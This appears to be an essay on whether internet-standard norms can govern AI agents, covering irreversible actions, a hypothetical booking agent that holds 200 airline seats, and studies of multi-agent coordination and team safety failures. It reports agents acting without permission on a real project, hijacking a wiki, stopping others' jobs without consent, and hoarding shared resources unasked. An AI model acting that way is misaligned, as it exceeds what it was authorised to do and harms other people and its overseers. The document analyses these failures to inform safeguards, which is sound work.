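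Informal sanctions come after the breach, when someone notices, complains and perhaps blocks the offender. Site owners can live with this if the breach is small, and a crawler that ignores robots.txt usually only copies pages and adds load to the server. Google Web Accelerator did worse when it deleted customers' pages, but it made the same mistake everywhere, and 37signals soon blocked it.

The worst thing an agent can do depends on which accounts and tools it has and what programs it can write. In July 2026, an agent being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted without permission against a real software project, although AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) lists the hijacking of a public wiki by a group of agents among the serious harms multi-agent systems have already caused.

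A low error rate is less reassuring when a breach is permanent. Suppose a model keeps a rule 99.9% of the time and a long task gives it 1,000 chances to break it. If the lapses are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A 99.9% rate would be excellent for Retry-After, since a single early retry does almost no harm, but dreadful for a rule against publishing a customer's medical records.

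Becker's condition also fits this case badly. It describes an operator who decides whether to break a rule, whereas a vendor decides how much to spend on making breaches rarer. The threat of a fine or a lawsuit gives the vendor a reason to spend more, but a penalty beyond what the company could pay adds no further incentive, and some harms could exceed that amount.

A better approach is to put a check before any irreversible action. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* suggests that a travel assistant might look up available seats freely but need a person's approval to confirm or pay for a booking. A shop can limit an agent's permissions, and a hotel can make agents' bookings cancellable for an hour. But people who receive too many requests for approval start agreeing without reading them, and limits on one account don't contain an agent that finds another way to reach its goal.

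The assumption holds well enough for agents that only read public pages, but it fails for agents that can pay, publish or delete. For those agents, a norm that relies on reputation after the fact is a poor substitute for a check before they act.

### Two hundred held seats

The fourth assumption is that a rule can specify what a program should do with a single request. Most of HTTP's rules work this way, as do the permissions in newer protocols. But a user might ask a booking agent to get 20 colleagues to a conference as cheaply as possible. Ten airlines each have one suitable flight, and all of them let customers hold seats for 24 hours without paying. Fares are changing quickly, so the agent holds 20 seats on each flight while it compares prices. The next day it buys 20 seats and releases the other 180.

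Each request passes every check. The user has authorized the agent to hold seats, and each airline allows a hold of that size. The agent signs its requests and waits whenever a server requests a delay. Each of the ten airlines has only one ordinary group enquiry in its logs, and any such enquiry may or may not end in a sale.

The harm falls on other travellers and on the airlines. If each flight had 30 seats left, only ten on each remain for anyone else. Some people will see a higher fare or a full plane and book something worse. A second agent looking for 20 seats can't hold them on any of the ten flights, and its vendor may make it hold seats earlier next time. If enough vendors do so, most of the remaining seats will be on hold. Download tools that opened nine connections led to the same kind of escalation.

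Simple bots can hoard seats too. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security problems, calls this "denial of inventory", and airlines charge travel agencies for "churning", which means repeatedly cancelling and rebooking a seat to hold it without paying. But someone who programs a bot to hoard seats knows what it will do. In this example, neither the user nor the vendor asked for hoarding. The agent chose it because it was a sensible way to compare prices, so a rule against malicious bots would not cover it.

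| Possible rule | Would it stop the agent? |
|---|---|
| One hold an hour at each airline | No, because each airline receives only one |
| A limit on seats held by one customer at one airline | Only if several of the flights belonged to the same airline |
| A guideline against holding more seats than the user needs | Yes, if the model adds up its own holds and follows the guideline |
| A fee of $5 for each seat held | Probably, since the plan would cost $1,000, but customers with one held seat would pay too |
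| A register of holds that all airlines share | Yes, but the airlines would be sharing their customers' travel plans |

Before the harm occurs, the total of 200 appears only in the agent's own record. The vendor's software can add up the holds without the model's help if the airlines' booking tools label them clearly. A useful rule would therefore cover the whole task and bind the vendor. For example, it could forbid an agent to hold, at any one time, more than twice as many seats as its user needs. Under that rule, the agent in the example could compare two flights at once but would have to release its seats on one before trying a third.

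TCP is a good precedent. Its congestion window also limits a running total that only the sender can count, but programs got round the limit by opening more connections. An agent could get round a limit on flight holds just as easily by giving each flight to a separate helper agent, so the rule would have to count holds by user. Different trades would also need different limits. The assumption fails outright, but engineers could still write rules for tasks whose running totals a vendor can count.

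### Separate agents for separate people

The fifth assumption is that a group of agents will behave acceptably if each agent does. Paliskara and colleagues tested this in 77 scenarios in which people with different goals shared something scarce. In some runs, one agent, the coordinator, served everyone. In others, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. The table gives results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

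| Shared resource | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |

In a fourth setting, groups of 4 to 16 people shared a food order or a booking, and one person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator fulfilled that request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

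In the computing task, many agents never acted. As the group grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A norm against touching other people's jobs would therefore protect the jobs' owners but might reduce the total useful work.

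In the food and booking tasks, the agent that placed the order often hadn't read the request. It had been sent the request in 94–99% of runs, but the request was in its context at the time of ordering in only 47–67%. Among the remedies Paliskara and colleagues tried, written rules against ordering early and overriding others helped the Claude agents, though these agents still did much worse than the coordinator. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages worked better. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases with this block, 73.1% succeeded, compared with 45.5% when rerun unchanged.

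This block turned a conduct norm into an interoperability rule. An agent that didn't listen to the others could no longer complete the order, so nobody had to persuade it to listen. In the clinic, written instructions were enough. The researchers told each agent to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from other callers and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5, above the coordinator's 84.3% without those instructions.

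Some of the gap between the formations arose because the coordinator saw everyone's requests, while a separate agent started with only its own user's. The researchers also designed the scenarios to create conflict and had no human teams for comparison. But the conditions resemble the open web in an important respect, because airlines' customers can't appoint one agent to serve them all. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that a team lead isn't always available in systems that arise on their own.

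### Teams with a shared goal

Agents from a single company can also do worse as a team. Srinivasan and colleagues asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals on the test set, which had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which alone brings the average to $1,080 per patient.

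The study compared one agent working alone with a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for the model alone. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only 5 for the older Opus 4.1. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so the gap doesn't always widen as models improve.

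Much of the difference on the sepsis task came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer stayed within its own part of the job. The teams tested the finished program less often, so they noticed fewer dangerous results, and when they did notice one, they were more likely to leave it for someone else to fix. In the researchers' statistical analysis, these differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap. No agent had broken its instructions, so this failure is hard to prevent with rules that address one agent at a time.

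Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the team. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The researchers also had the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work and share it with every programmer. In some teams, the manager put one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change anyone's code. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, averaged across the models.

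| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught than the ordinary team (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Safety specification | 15 |
| One agent working alone | 24 |
| Safety lead | 26 |
| Specification and safety lead | 32 |

The published specification helped modestly and unevenly. It seems to have made the agents' individual decisions more cautious, but it didn't make them test the program more often. Combining it with a safety lead worked most reliably on both programming tasks. This is some support for written norms, but the manager wrote this document for one project and its own team. An IETF specification would be more general, and no manager would hand it out. The study covers only Claude models.

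A standard for agents could adopt the more effective remedy by requiring each vendor to make one part of a team of agents responsible for the whole team's effect on other people's servers. In the booking example, that part could also count all the seats on hold, regardless of which helper agent had placed the holds.

Agents that run on the same model have a further problem, because the same evidence tends to lead them to the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs between them. Giving each agent a different number raised the average from 6.00 jobs to 7.25 for one model and from 5.04 to 7.25 for another, though a third model didn't change its choices at all. Giving all nine the same number didn't produce this improvement. Network engineers met the same problem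 with Ethernet. Two computers that transmit at once would collide again if they waited equally long before retrying, so each waits a random time. Agents that retry after an overload need similar randomness.

The assumption still holds, but less well. Simple senders caused the congestion collapses of the 1980s, and engineers fixed those with a rule that each sender could follow on its own. Some of the newer failures also have remedies, but most depend on a platform or vendor that can impose them.

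### Keeping pace

Robots.txt took 28 years to become an RFC, while Anthropic released the oldest and newest of the five models in Srinivasan and colleagues' study within about eight months. A working group that had based a rule for agent teams on the oldest model's sepsis results would have seen a small problem. Before the group finished its first draft, it would have seen a very large one in the newest model's results.

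In IETF minutes, Grace Rachmany observes that AI "moves and mutates fast" and asks how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework for agents. The minutes record no answer. Farrell wanted the group to wait until others had built something that worked, and then decide which gaps to fill. Weiqiang Cheng wanted working groups soon so that the IETF could keep up with other communities.

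The 28 years make the process look slower than it was, because the norm took hold long before the RFC. A norm can spread as fast as the main operators agree to it, and the shared training opt-out may yet spread this way. Rules about effects also last longer than rules about techniques. Retry-After dates from the 1990s and applies to an AI fetcher as written, while AIPREF has replaced its AI categories more than once in two years. Slow publication therefore weakens informal standards less than it first appears, as long as somebody has agreed on a rule to follow in the meantime.

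The process also assumes that people write the standards. Orie Steele drafted the agentproto minutes with Claude Code, giving it the human note-takers' minutes, the chat transcript and the slides. The draft names the model, Claude Opus 4.8, and invites the chairs and participants to correct mistakes. The chairs alone are responsible for the final version. This arrangement is sensible for minutes because everyone who spoke can correct them.

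AI-written contributions to the argument would be harder to handle. The chairs opened the session with the Note Well, which sets out the terms for contributing to the IETF. One term requires participants to disclose patents they know of that cover their contributions. This requirement depends on a person who has that knowledge and can answer for it, and it still works if that person used a model to write the text.

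Rough consensus may be more vulnerable, because it depends on reasons taking some effort to produce. Resnick's test protects a group against large numbers of people, since the chair could dismiss a hundred letters of support that contained no new information. But a company could now have a model write a hundred different technical objections, each with plausible reasons. The group would have to consider every one, and a volunteer chair might need months to establish that most are worthless.

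AI is also writing more of the software that has to follow the standards. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection from February 2026 that Claude Code alone would write more than 20% of the public code changes on GitHub by the end of the year. A model may therefore write a fetcher's code from an RFC. Engineers can test that code, and once it is in place it behaves the same way every time. It also takes engineers less work to produce, which removes one reason for leaving out support for Retry-After.
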